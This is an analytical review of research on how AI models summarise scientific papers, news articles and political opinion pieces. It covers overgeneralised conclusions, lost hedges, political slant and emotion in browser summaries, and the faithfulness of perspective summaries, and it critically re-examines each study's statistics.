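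The summaries of abstracts from general science journals showed little or no increase in broad conclusions. Subtracting the medical abstracts from the totals shows that 88 of the 100 science abstracts already had a broad conclusion. Given the plain request, GPT-4 Turbo produced 91 summaries with broad conclusions, and the other three models tested on these abstracts produced 88 or fewer. So nearly all the measured effect comes from medicine, where leading journals tend to report results in the past tense. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newer models only on medical texts.

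Claude models did best, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommend them for summarising science, reporting that the models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet doubled the number of broad conclusions from 20 to 40, close to ChatGPT-4.5's 41. The paper lists ChatGPT-4.5, but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among six models that overgeneralised significantly, because their p-values were 0.047 and 0.064 respectively. Neither meets the paper's stricter threshold of 0.025 for this analysis. The results support recommending Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

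NEJM Journal Watch publishes short summaries of medical research, written by experts for doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise 100 clinical articles that it had covered, then compared the results with the experts' summaries. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of containing a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). This odds ratio ranged from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, used without its chat interface, to about 29 for DeepSeek.

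Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this as chatbots being five times more likely to oversimplify, which is a common misreading of odds ratios. The odds are the number of broad summaries divided by the number of restricted ones, and they grow much faster than the share of broad summaries when that share is large. For LLaMA 3.3, the odds ratio against the original abstracts was 39, but the raw counts with the plain request were 89 and 20, a ratio of about four and a half. The gap between the models and the experts is still large. However, experts writing for other experts are a demanding comparison, and Peters and Chin-Yee note that a university press office might exaggerate more.

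### Prompts, temperature and newer models

Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (1.11 to 3.26) compared with the plain request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception and improved. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the effect is similar to what happens when people are told not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop. A simpler possibility is that models don't treat a change of tense as an inaccuracy, so the instruction didn't discourage it. That would explain why the prompt didn't help, but not why it made broad conclusions more likely.

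The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At 0, a model nearly always picks the most likely next word. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7, so they recommend 0 for important work. *From 'May' to 'Is'* reports a contrasting result. When models rewrote single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, they changed the expressed certainty more often at temperature 0, mostly by raising it. The two studies used different models, and the first measured how widely a claim applies while the second measured how sure it sounds. Relying on temperature to solve either problem would be unwise, and many chat apps don't let users change it.

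Newer models mostly did worse than older ones. With the plain request, the excess of broad conclusions rose from 31 to 69 between LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.3, from 30 to 45 between GPT-4 Turbo and ChatGPT-4o, and from −1 to 11 to 20 across three versions of Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee's main explanation is that developers train models on human ratings of their answers. If raters prefer answers that sound confident and apply to many people, models learn to leave out qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that later training may disrupt skills a model had already learned.

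They tested neither explanation. As partial support for the first, they mention that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a research preview, overgeneralised less than most of the other new models. They reason that a model still in development has had less of this tuning, but one model is weak evidence.

### When a broader claim is an error

Summaries for the public have to leave things out. Someone who asks what a diabetes trial found may not want the dose, the comparison or the number of weeks, and "was superior to placebo through 26 weeks" doesn't tell them whether the drug might help their child. Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on what summaries are for.

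Peters and Chin-Yee accept that science advances by generalising from samples and that the public reasonably wants to know what results mean for people now. They did not judge whether the evidence justified any of the broader claims. They compared the summaries with the source texts because a user who asks for a summary has not asked for a broader conclusion, and the original researchers may have had good reason to keep theirs narrow.

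That is a sensible counting rule, but it groups very different changes together. In one abstract, bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers. DeepSeek wrote that the study concluded that surgery "is associated" with fewer, and kept both the comparison with patients who had no surgery and the limit to adults with obesity. Few readers would be misled by this change, yet it counts as an overgeneralisation just as the dulaglutide summary does. The 26 to 73% therefore measures how often summaries broadened a claim, and the share that would give someone a false belief is probably smaller.

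Wording has a modest effect on how widely readers think a research finding applies. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people 18 research conclusions, each worded as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense or with a hedge. On a five-point scale of how widely the finding applied, the past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than the generics and the hedged versions 0.30 lower. Laypeople also took the generics to apply more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, so a scientist who writes one may not realise how broadly the public will read it.

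In the same study, human participants and AI models chose the wording that would best report a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect. Among the human participants, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unhedged version 52% of the time, often on the grounds that hedging makes a result harder for non-experts to use. DeepSeek-V3.1's choices mostly matched those of the human participants. Laypeople and experts had similar preferences, which weakens the argument that ordinary readers need the simpler claim. They might still understand it better, since the study did not test understanding. But "this study suggests" adds only three words and makes clear that the claim rests on one study.

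### Abstracts that have already lost their caution

A model can keep a hedge only if the source has one. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared abstracts from four leading AI conferences before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using a collection of 44,946 papers. Hedges such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The average abstract had 177 words in both periods, so hedges went from about one in every three abstracts to one in every four. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" hardly changed, from 9.29 to 9.25 per 1,000 words.

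Jang and colleagues think that authors' use of language models is a likely cause. If researchers had simply become bolder, they argue, assertive words should have increased as well. They also found more stock phrases, such as "existing methods often", which became about ten times as common. But the study didn't identify which authors had used a language model, and the field's topics and habits changed over the same years. Caution in scientific writing may also have been declining since before ChatGPT existed. Thelwall cites a count of hedges in 2,652 articles from the journal *Science*, which found a decline between 1997 and 2021.

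The trend probably isn't limited to machine learning. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) compared recent scientific writing with predictions from earlier trends. Words expressing certainty were more common than expected in AI, quantitative biology, statistics and the medical preprints on medRxiv. This differs from the flat count of assertive words in *SciZoom*, perhaps because the two studies counted different words.

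Paywalls and copyright often keep AI companies from using full articles, so a summariser may not have access to the caution that authors express outside the abstract. This concern motivated a May 2026 study in which Thelwall found that abstracts in many fields claim more than discussion sections do. Thelwall gave an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 120B, the full text of about 34,000 articles from eight journals and asked it to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors stated their main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusions. Among the about 14,000 articles that got a rating for all three, the discussion had the lowest average rating in six of the journals, including *Healthcare* and *Electronics*.

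No humans checked the model's ratings. Thelwall considers that unnecessary because what matters here is how strong a claim looks to a model. But the model had each paper's full text when it rated the sections, and no model in the study had to answer questions or write summaries from abstracts alone. The study shows that papers in many fields contain caution that an AI could miss by reading only the abstract. It did not measure how much more confident the AI would sound as a result.

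If a summary copies an overstated claim from an abstract, the two will match, so the claim has to be compared with the study's evidence. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this for machine-learning papers. The system takes a claim from the abstract or introduction, searches the rest of the paper for relevant passages, tables and figures, and scores the claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated).

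To train it, they had eight language models label 10,641 claims from 872 papers. The models scored each claim using the paper alone, then again with each of the paper's peer reviews, because reviewers often complain about overstated claims. Seeing the reviews raised the scores slightly, by 0.028 on average.

In one demonstration, James and colleagues wrote several versions of a claim, all based on the same evidence, about how embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent sentences, move during training. A version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85 because the paper contained experiments but no proof. One that called the movement "consistent" and said it "clarifies" neglected regions scored 0.6. A plainer "We find that" version scored 0.2, and one beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1.

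Two human experts rated 30 claims for comparison, and the agreement was reasonable (0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). That is a small check on a system that learned its standards from other language models. Still, scores from such a system could be used to make a summary more cautious than its source when an abstract oversells the study.

### Tests on 2026 models

Nobody seems to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment with 2026 models, but two related studies include some. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, models rewrote single scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the findings, GPT-5.4 changed 46% and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 70%. Human-written news stories about the same findings changed 24%, although their writers had other goals and could add context. Gemini mostly made the findings sound more certain, while GPT-5.4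 made them sound less certain roughly twice as often as more certain.

The same researchers also had five smaller models summarise, paraphrase and simplify 500 academic abstracts. Between 15% and 25% of the claims they could match to the original changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. These numbers are less reliable because the researchers had checked their scoring method against human judgements for single sentences but not for whole abstracts.

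When models rewrote single findings under two general instructions, also telling them to keep the original certainty made increases and decreases in certainty roughly equal. About 40% of the rewrites still changed the certainty, so this balance is little help to someone reading one summary.

The other study looked at research agents, AI systems that search for documents and write a long report with citations. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) took the main conclusions from each report. One model collected evidence for them from the cited documents, and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted them. A judge model then scored each conclusion from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant that it was materially stronger than the evidence. On questions from one benchmark, 27% of the conclusions scored 3 or more for GPT Sol 5.6,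 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude's advantage in Peters and Chin-Yee's test did not carry over to this task.

This happens partly because the agents barely read their sources. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the documents it cited and otherwise relied on search snippets, typically under 600 characters. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave each model the full text of those documents, instructions to match its claims to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions that were materially too strong.

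| What the model was given | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

This comes close to testing Thelwall's prediction. Having the full text made the models less overconfident, but only slightly unless they were also told to use it carefully. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, a general request for accuracy made summaries worse. The instructions here may have worked better because they addressed the strength of claims, or because the models were much newer.

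The percentages depend heavily on the judge. When it rated a conclusion as materially too strong, a human annotator agreed only 62% of the time, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

One example of an improved conclusion is about how AI systems can keep learning without losing what they already know. The web-search version recommended that protection for old knowledge be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", although some of the cited papers had found that freezing parts of a model works. The version written with the full documents and the instructions still recommended protecting old knowledge, but listed freezing among the ways to do it.

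## News articles summarised in web browsers

The results so far depended a good deal on prompts that researchers had written, but someone reading the news in a browser usually just clicks a button. To find out what that person sees, Xia and colleagues wrote a script that opened news pages in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. The script requested a summary through each browser's default option and saved it. Google's Gemini writes the summaries in Chrome, and Microsoft's Copilot writes them in Edge. Xia and colleagues collected the summaries in February and March 2026 and published the audit in July.

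The articles appeared between January 2024 and June 2025, a period that included a presidential election, Donald Trump's trials and the first months of his second term. Of the 15 American outlets, five lean left (including MSNBC and *The New York Times*), five are centrist (including Reuters) and five lean right (including Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal*). The researchers randomly picked 1,000 articles with political headlines from each outlet, then dropped very short pieces, video pages and articles that any of the browsers had failed to summarise. This left 13,777 articles and 41,331 summaries. They had also wanted to include Breitbart and ZeroHedge, but the browsers consistently refused to summarise those sites. The sample is mostly reporting, though about 7% of the articles consist mainly of personal opinion or anecdote.

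GPT-5.2 rated the political slant of every article and summary on a five-point scale from far left (−2) to far right (2). It was instructed to judge the author's framing, tone and evaluative language. It also rated the stance towards each party as negative, neutral or positive, and anger and fear as absent, moderate or strong. A smaller classifier, trained on more than 6 million news posts from Facebook, marked each text as negative or not.

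To check the scores, two people labelled 25 of the articles and their 75 summaries. They gave the same slant rating 79% of the time, and GPT-5.2 matched one of them 80% of the time, so the model was about as reliable as a second person on slant. Most disagreements were between neighbouring points on the scale. On fear, the model agreed with a person on only 74% of texts, while the two people agreed with each other on 83%.

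### Most slanted articles stayed slanted

The table counts the texts that scored as slanted or emotional at all, whether moderately or strongly.

| | Articles | Edge summaries | Chrome summaries | Comet summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 2,919 | 2,182 | 2,294 | 2,666 |
| Right-leaning | 2,477 | 1,292 | 2,133 | 2,469 |
| Either slant | 5,396 | 3,474 | 4,427 | 5,135 |
| Negative | 6,759 | 4,857 | 4,824 | 5,283 |
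| Angry | 8,198 | 2,788 | 4,582 | 5,592 |
| Fearful | 10,693 | 9,001 | 9,891 | 9,969 |

Edge cut the number of slanted texts by 36%, Chrome by 18% and Comet by 5%. The number of right-leaning texts was almost the same in Comet's summaries as in the original articles.

Xia and colleagues report that, on average, 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones got a less slanted summary. The paper's title says that the browsers "reduce political bias", which is right about the direction, but about 72% of slanted articles still got a slanted summary, including some that went only from strongly to moderately slanted. The browsers reduced strong slant more. Of the articles, 214 scored at one end of the scale or the other, compared with 32 of Edge's summaries, 58 of Chrome's and 140 of Comet's.

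The totals fell by less than the rates suggest because some neutral articles got slanted summaries. The paper's overview gives the rate as 2.6%, but in its detailed results 94.7% of neutral articles got neutral summaries, which leaves 5.3%. The overview figures are plain averages of the two directions. Its figure for reduced slant, 30.8%, is the average of 28.3% and 33.3%, and 2.6% is evidently the average of the shares of neutral articles that moved left and right. Those two shares should be added, since an article can only move one way.

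There are also far more neutral articles than slanted ones. In an average browser, about 1,500 slanted articles became neutral and about 440 neutral articles gained a slant, a ratio of between three and four to one. The overview's rates of 30.8% and 2.6% differ by a factor of about twelve. The two counts were closest for Comet, whose published rates imply that roughly 1,000 articles lost their slant and 750 gained one. Scoring errors probably account for some of the changes in both directions but would largely cancel out in the totals, so the table is a safer guide than the rates.

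When a summary gave a neutral article a slant, it was usually the publishing outlet's slant. Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% got right-leaning summaries and 1% got left-leaning ones. Among those from left-leaning outlets, 6% got left-leaning summaries and almost none got right-leaning ones. Articles that went against their outlet's politics were the most likely to lose their slant. The browsers softened 62% of right-leaning articles in left-leaning outlets, compared with 42% in centrist ones. Perhaps a familiar masthead pushes the summary towards the outlet's usual politics, or perhaps the articles differ in ways that a five-point scale misses. Testing the same text under different mastheads would help to settle this.

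The results also varied by subject. The browsers moved neutral articles on gender and diversity left 14% of the time and right 3% of the time. On immigration, they softened 36% of right-leaning articles and 16% of left-leaning ones. On guns, they softened 36% of left-leaning articles and 28% of right-leaning ones. The result on guns contrasts with an earlier finding in *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024), where several models' summaries of articles on five divisive issues tilted towards the Democrats, most of all on gun control. The two studies used different models and measures, but it would be unwise to assume that AI summaries have one fixed political lean.

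A neutral summary may also be harder to produce from several articles than from one. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested open-weight models on sets with equal numbers of left-, centre- and right-leaning articles. A fair summary of such a set should be centrist, but only 4% to 22% of each model's summaries were. Most models produced more right-leaning summaries than a balanced set would justify, while the smaller Qwen models leaned left.

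### Why praise for Republicans faded more often

The browsers treated the two parties differently. The table shows the share of articles whose stance towards each party became more neutral in the summary.

| Stance of the article | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Republican | 835 | 53% | 40% | 31% | 41.2% |
| Anti-Republican | 4,203 | 24% | 24% | 20% | 22.6% |
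| Pro-Democratic | 752 | 37% | 38% | 30% | 34.9% |
| Anti-Democratic | 2,136 | 37% | 33% | 30% | 33.3% |

The 33.0% in the paper's overview is the average of the four rates. More than half of the partisan stances were anti-Republican, and those were the least likely to soften, so giving every article equal weight lowers the figure to 28.6%.

Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles and their 60 summaries, and concluded that the articles themselves explain at least part of the difference. Writers often convey praise through emphasis, a flattering frame or one-sided quotation, all of which are easily lost in a summary. Criticism tends to be the substance of an article, such as a list of a policy's failures, which a summary can hardly leave out. Xia and colleagues also noticed that anti-Republican articles tended to focus on the criticism throughout, whereas criticism of Democrats was more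 often a side theme in an article praising Republicans. In the full sample, 27% of anti-Democratic articles were also pro-Republican, but only 14% of anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic.

This is plausible, but those percentages can't account for much of the gap. Suppose that browsers treat both parties identically and soften criticism more often when it appears alongside praise for the other side. To produce rates of 33.3% and 22.6% from overlaps of 27% and 14%, they would have to soften the criticism in about 93% of the mixed articles and 11% of the rest. No other contrast in the audit is nearly that large. Criticism of Democrats might also be a side theme in many other articles, but 20 articles are too few to tell.

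Subject matter doesn't fully explain the difference either. A criminal conviction is hard to summarise favourably to the defendant, and articles on Trump's legal cases were much less likely than others to lose their stance towards Republicans. But in a statistical model that adjusts for topic, outlet leaning and article length, the odds of Chrome softening a pro-Republican article were still about 3.7 times the odds for an anti-Republican one.

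Edge gives the strongest reason to suspect that the summariser itself changes an article's stance. Edge, Chrome and Comet all summarised the same articles. Chrome and Comet softened praise for the two parties at nearly the same rate, while Edge softened it in 53% of pro-Republican articles and 37% of pro-Democratic ones. For example, Comet wrote that one article argues it is misleading to blame Trump, while Edge wrote that the same article discusses whether Trump is responsible.

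Edge also usually introduced its text as a "clear, concise summary", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues accept that Edge may be biased towards toning down pro-Republican content. They used Edge with an institutional subscription and the other two browsers without one, so an ordinary user might see slightly different summaries.

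### Less anger, and sometimes more fear

The summaries changed the articles' anger more than their politics. On average, the browsers reduced anger when summarising 56.1% of angry articles, and introduced it for only 2.3% of articles that had none. Edge reduced anger for 73% of angry articles and Comet for 42%. The browsers reduced negative language for an average of 34.8% of the articles that contained it, and introduced it for 8.8% of the others.

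Fear was much more persistent. Summaries reduced it for 21.2% of fearful articles, usually by one step, and the published counts imply that they removed it entirely for only about 13% of fearful articles. They introduced fear for 11.7% of the articles that had none. The rates of reduction and introduction were 17% and 14% in Comet, and 27% and 6% in Edge. On immigration, crime and the Middle East, the browsers introduced fear slightly more often than they reduced it, although those differences could easily be due to chance.

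One reason may be that anger depends more on a writer's choice of words, and fear more on what happened. Inoshita (2026), in *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control*, told GPT-4.1-mini to make 800 short news texts less emotional without changing the facts. The average anger score fell by 29%, as the model replaced words like "outrage" with words like "reported", but the fear score barely changed. Sports and business stories became noticeably calmer, but world news hardly changed, because events such as explosions still had to be mentioned. GPT-5.2 found fear in 78% of the articles in the browser audit, which suggests that it too was often responding to the events.

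That explains why fear in an article survives in its summary, but not how summaries add fear. Xia and colleagues read 70 articles that had scored as free of fear but whose summaries from all three browsers were more fearful. They found very little made-up content. Most often, a summary had turned a gradual argument into a blunt claim and weakened or dropped the hedges. An MSNBC article discussed, over 20 paragraphs, a proposal to send Americans "DOGE dividend checks" out of savings from government cuts, with arithmetic and quotations from both sides. The summaries began by stating that the cheques would almost certainly never arrive. Summaries of a nuanced report in The Hill on a contested Democratic primary used words like "flashpoint" and "tension".

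In one odd case, the order of events alone changed the stance. The article said that firefighters had a blaze under control and then described how it began. The summaries described the outbreak first, so readers learned of the danger before learning that the fire was under control.

Summaries that were more negative than their articles followed much the same pattern, putting the criticism near the top and leaving out the mitigating context. It is unclear how often the more fearful summaries would frighten anyone, because news that a cheque isn't coming is more disappointing than scary, and GPT-5.2 agreed with people less on fear than on any other measure.

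### Do shorter texts simply score as calmer?

If summaries score as calmer just because they are short, the audit mostly measures compression. The appendices give a partial answer.

The statistical models for slant and emotion adjust for article length. Longer articles, which presumably lose more in a summary, were more likely to lose their anger, fear and party stance. An article one standard deviation longer than average had about 60% higher odds of losing some of its anger. Length made no significant difference to the loss of left–right slant. Compression probably explains some of the drop in anger, but there is less reason to think it explains the drop in slant.

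Unlike the accuracy model, none of these models adjusts for summary length. If Edge writes shorter summaries than Comet, that could explain part of the difference between them. A simple baseline would be to score the opening of each article, cut to the length of its summary. Without such a baseline, it is impossible to tell how much of the softening would occur in any short text.

Short texts can score as slanted when the slant is deliberate. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, asked models for politically slanted summaries of about 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 89% of GPT-5's left-wing summaries and about 60% of its right-wing ones. It labelled most of those it missed as centrist. They also had nine models rate 12,000 full articles and compared the ratings with reference labels. Even the most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was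 right only 48% of the time, and the commercial models chose "centre" too often. If GPT-5.2 also chooses "centre" too often, and does so more when a text offers fewer clues, the audit overstates how much slant the browsers removed.

A calm tone could mislead the rater too. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, compared expert labels of news articles with labels from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Without extra training, the models regularly exaggerated how much sentiment towards a topic affects an article's perceived ideology. They were better at identifying the direction of the effect than its size. If a summary removed an article's anger, such a model would rate it as politically milder than a person would.

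Another problem is that the instructions for rating slant required GPT-5.2 to ignore any viewpoint that a text's author merely quotes, paraphrases or describes. Under this rule, the praise in the attributed summary of the Leeford column might not count. Some summaries that scored as less slanted may therefore have kept the slant but attributed it. The effect is probably small, because the instructions for rating party stance had no such rule, and stances towards the parties softened about as often as slant did.

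Xia and colleagues measured texts, but not their effect on readers. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), a language model replaced the emotive and moralised words in MSNBC opinion headlines, which were then shown to conservatives. The changes made no difference to how the conservatives rated the headlines. Readers became more receptive only in a second study, where the changes extended to the ideological framing. If summaries work like headlines, a browser that removes emotive words but keeps the one-sided selection of facts may change readers' opinions of an article very little.

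### Accuracy and the earlier audits

On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary, with 88.3% for Edge, 83.4% for Comet and 76.6% for Chrome. The outlet's politics made no significant difference. Still, most summaries had at least one sentence that the article did not fully support. Only 42% of Comet's summaries, 25% of Edge's and 12% of Chrome's had none.

One annotator checked 880 sentences from 90 summaries and found 163 that the article contradicted or did not confirm. Some were harmless. In 19, the browser had added true background, such as the fact that the Sensex is an Indian stock index, and another 19 drew on something else on the page, such as the title of a video. Nine contained a claim with no basis in the article. These nine were only about 1% of the sentences, but each was in a different summary, so one summary in ten contained an invented claim.

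The errors that bear most on stance were more common. The browser misattributed information in 51 sentences, often by merging two speakers. One article quoted a rights advocate who expected about 200 immigration agents to begin sweeps in Chicago before dawn, and local officials who expected sweeps in general. The summary also attributed the advocate's details to the officials. Another 37 sentences overstated or overinterpreted what the article implied. Together, these errors affected 88 sentences, or about one per summary.

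Xia and colleagues describe their results as better than earlier manual audits would suggest. The BBC published the first of those audits in February 2025. It asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news, and its own journalists found significant issues in 51% of the answers, Owen (2025) reported for Nieman Lab. According to The Hill's *‘Significant inaccuracies’ found in AI-generated news summaries*, 19% of the answers that cited the BBC introduced factual errors.

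The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then repeated the exercise with the BBC and 21 other organisations. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 2,709 answers in 14 languages, from May and June 2025. Journalists found a significant issue in 45% of the answers and significant accuracy problems in 20%. For the BBC, the share of answers with a significant issue had fallen to 37%.

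Much of the contrast arises because the browser audit reports the share of sentences that are supported, while the broadcasters report the share of answers with something wrong. In the EBU audit, 81% of answers had an issue of some kind. Between 58% and 88% of the browser summaries, depending on the browser, had at least one unsupported sentence. The standards still differ, since an unsupported sentence may only add that the Sensex is Indian, which an EBU journalist would be unlikely to object to. But the gap is smaller than a comparison of 83% with 45% suggests.

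The assistants also had a harder task than the browsers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) notes that a chatbot answering questions about fresh news has to search the web, judge sources of uncertain quality and reconcile accounts that may conflict. A browser summarising an open page already has its source. Sourcing was the most common problem in the EBU audit, with significant issues in 31% of all answers and 72% of Gemini's. The audit also tested versions about nine months older than those in the browsers. The two sets of results can therefore both be right, and good performance on an open page doesn't mean the same company's chatbot will answer a news question well.

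The EBU's journalists also checked whether assistants had added opinions that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster. They found significant cases in 6% of the answers that drew on a broadcaster's content, and in 11% of Gemini's. ChatGPT, for example, cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF for the view that Trump's methods of setting tariffs were simplistic and even flawed, but RTBF had used neither word.

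Other answers distorted their sources by leaving out information. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, researchers recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those. ChatGPT's version implied that climate change had intensified about one event in nine, when the researchers had found that it intensified most of the events they could study.

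## Political opinion pieces and moral language

A summary of an opinion column should not be toned down, even though toning down a news report may help its reader. Someone who asks for a summary of a column on gun control wants to know what the columnist thinks and how strongly. The same is true of a speech in parliament or a report built around campaigners' condemnation of a policy. When several writers disagree, a good summary also has to keep their views distinct.

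### Separating the left's view from the right's

*Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) introduces PoliSum, a benchmark that tests whether models can summarize opposing political views separately. Its passages come from The Flip Side, a publication that collects passages by left- and right-leaning American commentators on one controversy at a time and sums up each side in a short statement. PoliSum covers 907 controversies, with about five passages from each side. A model receives all the passages on a controversy mixed together, without being told which side each belongs to, and has to write one sentence on what the left thinks and another on what the right thinks.

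The left and the right often argue about different things, so a neutral blend of their views would represent nobody. For example, The Flip Side summarized the left's view of the Hollywood strike as being that the strikers are right because AI will soon threaten workers in many industries, and the right's view as being that Hollywood's troubles come from embracing leftist politics.

The 11 models ranged from older summarisers such as BART and T5 to GPT-4o. Six political science students rated summaries by Mistral 7B, Mixtral and GPT-4o, and The Flip Side's own human-written summaries. They judged whether each summary got the side's attitude right, identified what the attitude was about, matched its intensity, gave reasons that the passages supported, and reflected how far the passages agreed. GPT-4o scored highest on all five criteria. Its lead over the human-written summaries was largest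 on reasons, partly because its sentences were twice as long.

Even GPT-4o could change the character of a view. The Flip Side summarised one conservative reaction as "The right applauds Barrett's confirmation", referring to the Supreme Court justice Amy Coney Barrett. GPT-4o wrote that the right argues Republicans followed historical norms while Democrats politicised the process. That reads as a defence against an accusation and gives little hint of celebration. Mistral and Mixtral also wrote about norms, because all three models relied on the same few passages.

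Deas and McKeown conclude that every model struggled to stay faithful to the intended side. The evidence is good for the weaker models. T5, Flan-T5 and Mistral took words about equally from left and right passages whichever side they were summarising, and BART always took more from the right. But the larger Llama models and GPT-4o drew mainly on the intended side.

The case against these better models rests on two automatic metrics, SummaC and AlignScore. All the models scored far below a baseline that simply copied a sentence from the passages, but a copied sentence is bound to score well. The metrics can also be badly wrong. Deas and McKeown saw no noticeable error in either of a pair of summaries that Llama 3.0 70B wrote about Attorney General William Barr's testimony to Congress, yet on AlignScore, which runs from 0 to 100, the left's summary scored 0.8 and the right's 94.4. Their automatic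 measures of attitude, object and intensity were no more useful for individual summaries, because their correlations with the students' ratings were all between −0.10 and 0.09.

### Testing the metrics, then choosing the best of nine

Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, checked the metrics before relying on them. Five annotators marked the most important excerpts in 50 documents from PoliSum, and a language model rewrote the excerpts as short key points. The researchers then assembled 370 summaries from known mixtures of correct and incorrect points. The incorrect ones came from the opposing side or reversed a real point. In one summary, a critic's complaint that Ron DeSantis's election police would threaten democracy became praise for strengthening it. Because they knew what had gone into each summary, they could calculate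 its true scores:

coverage = correct points in the summary ÷ key points in the source

faithfulness = correct points in the summary ÷ all points in the summary

If a source makes four key points and the summary includes two of them plus one from the other side, coverage is 0.5 and faithfulness is 0.67.

SummaC scores had almost no correlation with true faithfulness (−0.02), so the half of PoliSum's automatic evidence on faithfulness that relies on them can be set aside. The correlation was 0.65 for AlignScore and 0.71 for an LLM judge. But AlignScore was better at picking the more faithful of two summaries of the same article. It was right 77% of the time, compared with 54% for the LLM judge and 50% for guessing. The LLM judge was reliable on both tests when it measured coverage.

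Ri and colleagues recommend reranking, in which Llama 3.1 8B writes nine summaries and a judge model picks the best. In a second version, they also trained Llama to prefer its own higher-scoring summaries. Human annotators then compared the key points in the summaries with those in the documents.

| Method | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.347 | 0.642 |
| Reranking | 0.410 | 0.673 |
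| Reranking plus training | 0.437 | 0.724 |

Reranking alone improved coverage more than faithfulness. This would be expected if the judge was poor at choosing the more faithful summary, but Ri and colleagues reranked with a larger judge than the one that scored 54%, and it may have been better at this. Having several copies of the model debate, or having one revise its own draft, brought little improvement.

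Even the best method left out 2.5 of about 4.2 key points on average. A very short summary has to omit something, so it is more worrying that, even with reranking and training, more than a quarter of the points in an average summary had no basis in that side's documents. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might do better with a plain prompt.

### Keeping a writer's moral words

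Choosing the right points doesn't guarantee that a summary expresses them as strongly as the source. Liscio and colleagues looked for prompts that would preserve moral language, meaning words that present an action as right or wrong. They used a collection of 400 news articles in which annotators had already marked such words, and kept 60 for testing. Llama 3 70B, Command R+ and DeepSeek R1 summarised each article in up to 200 words, using five methods:

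- **Plain:** a simple request for a summary.
- **Direct:** a request to preserve the article's moral framing.
- **Model's list:** the model lists the moral words in the article, then tries to keep them.
- **Human list:** the model receives the annotators' list and tries to keep those words.
- **Classifier's list:** a smaller model, trained on the annotations, supplies the list.

People rated only Llama's summaries. Crowd workers highlighted the passages of an article that they considered morally framed, then rated how well each summary preserved them. Eight experts in media and communication each read three articles and rated the summaries as a whole. The last column shows QAFactEval, an automatic measure of factual consistency.

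| Method | Moral words kept | Crowd rating (1–5) | Expert rating (1–5) | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.85 | 3.15 | 2.83 | 3.76 |
| Direct | 6.49 | 3.22 | 3.46 | 3.45 |
| Model's list | 7.31 | 3.20 | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Human list | 10.02 | 3.33 | 3.71 | 3.72 |
| Classifier's list | 8.75 | 3.40 | 3.96 | 3.70 |

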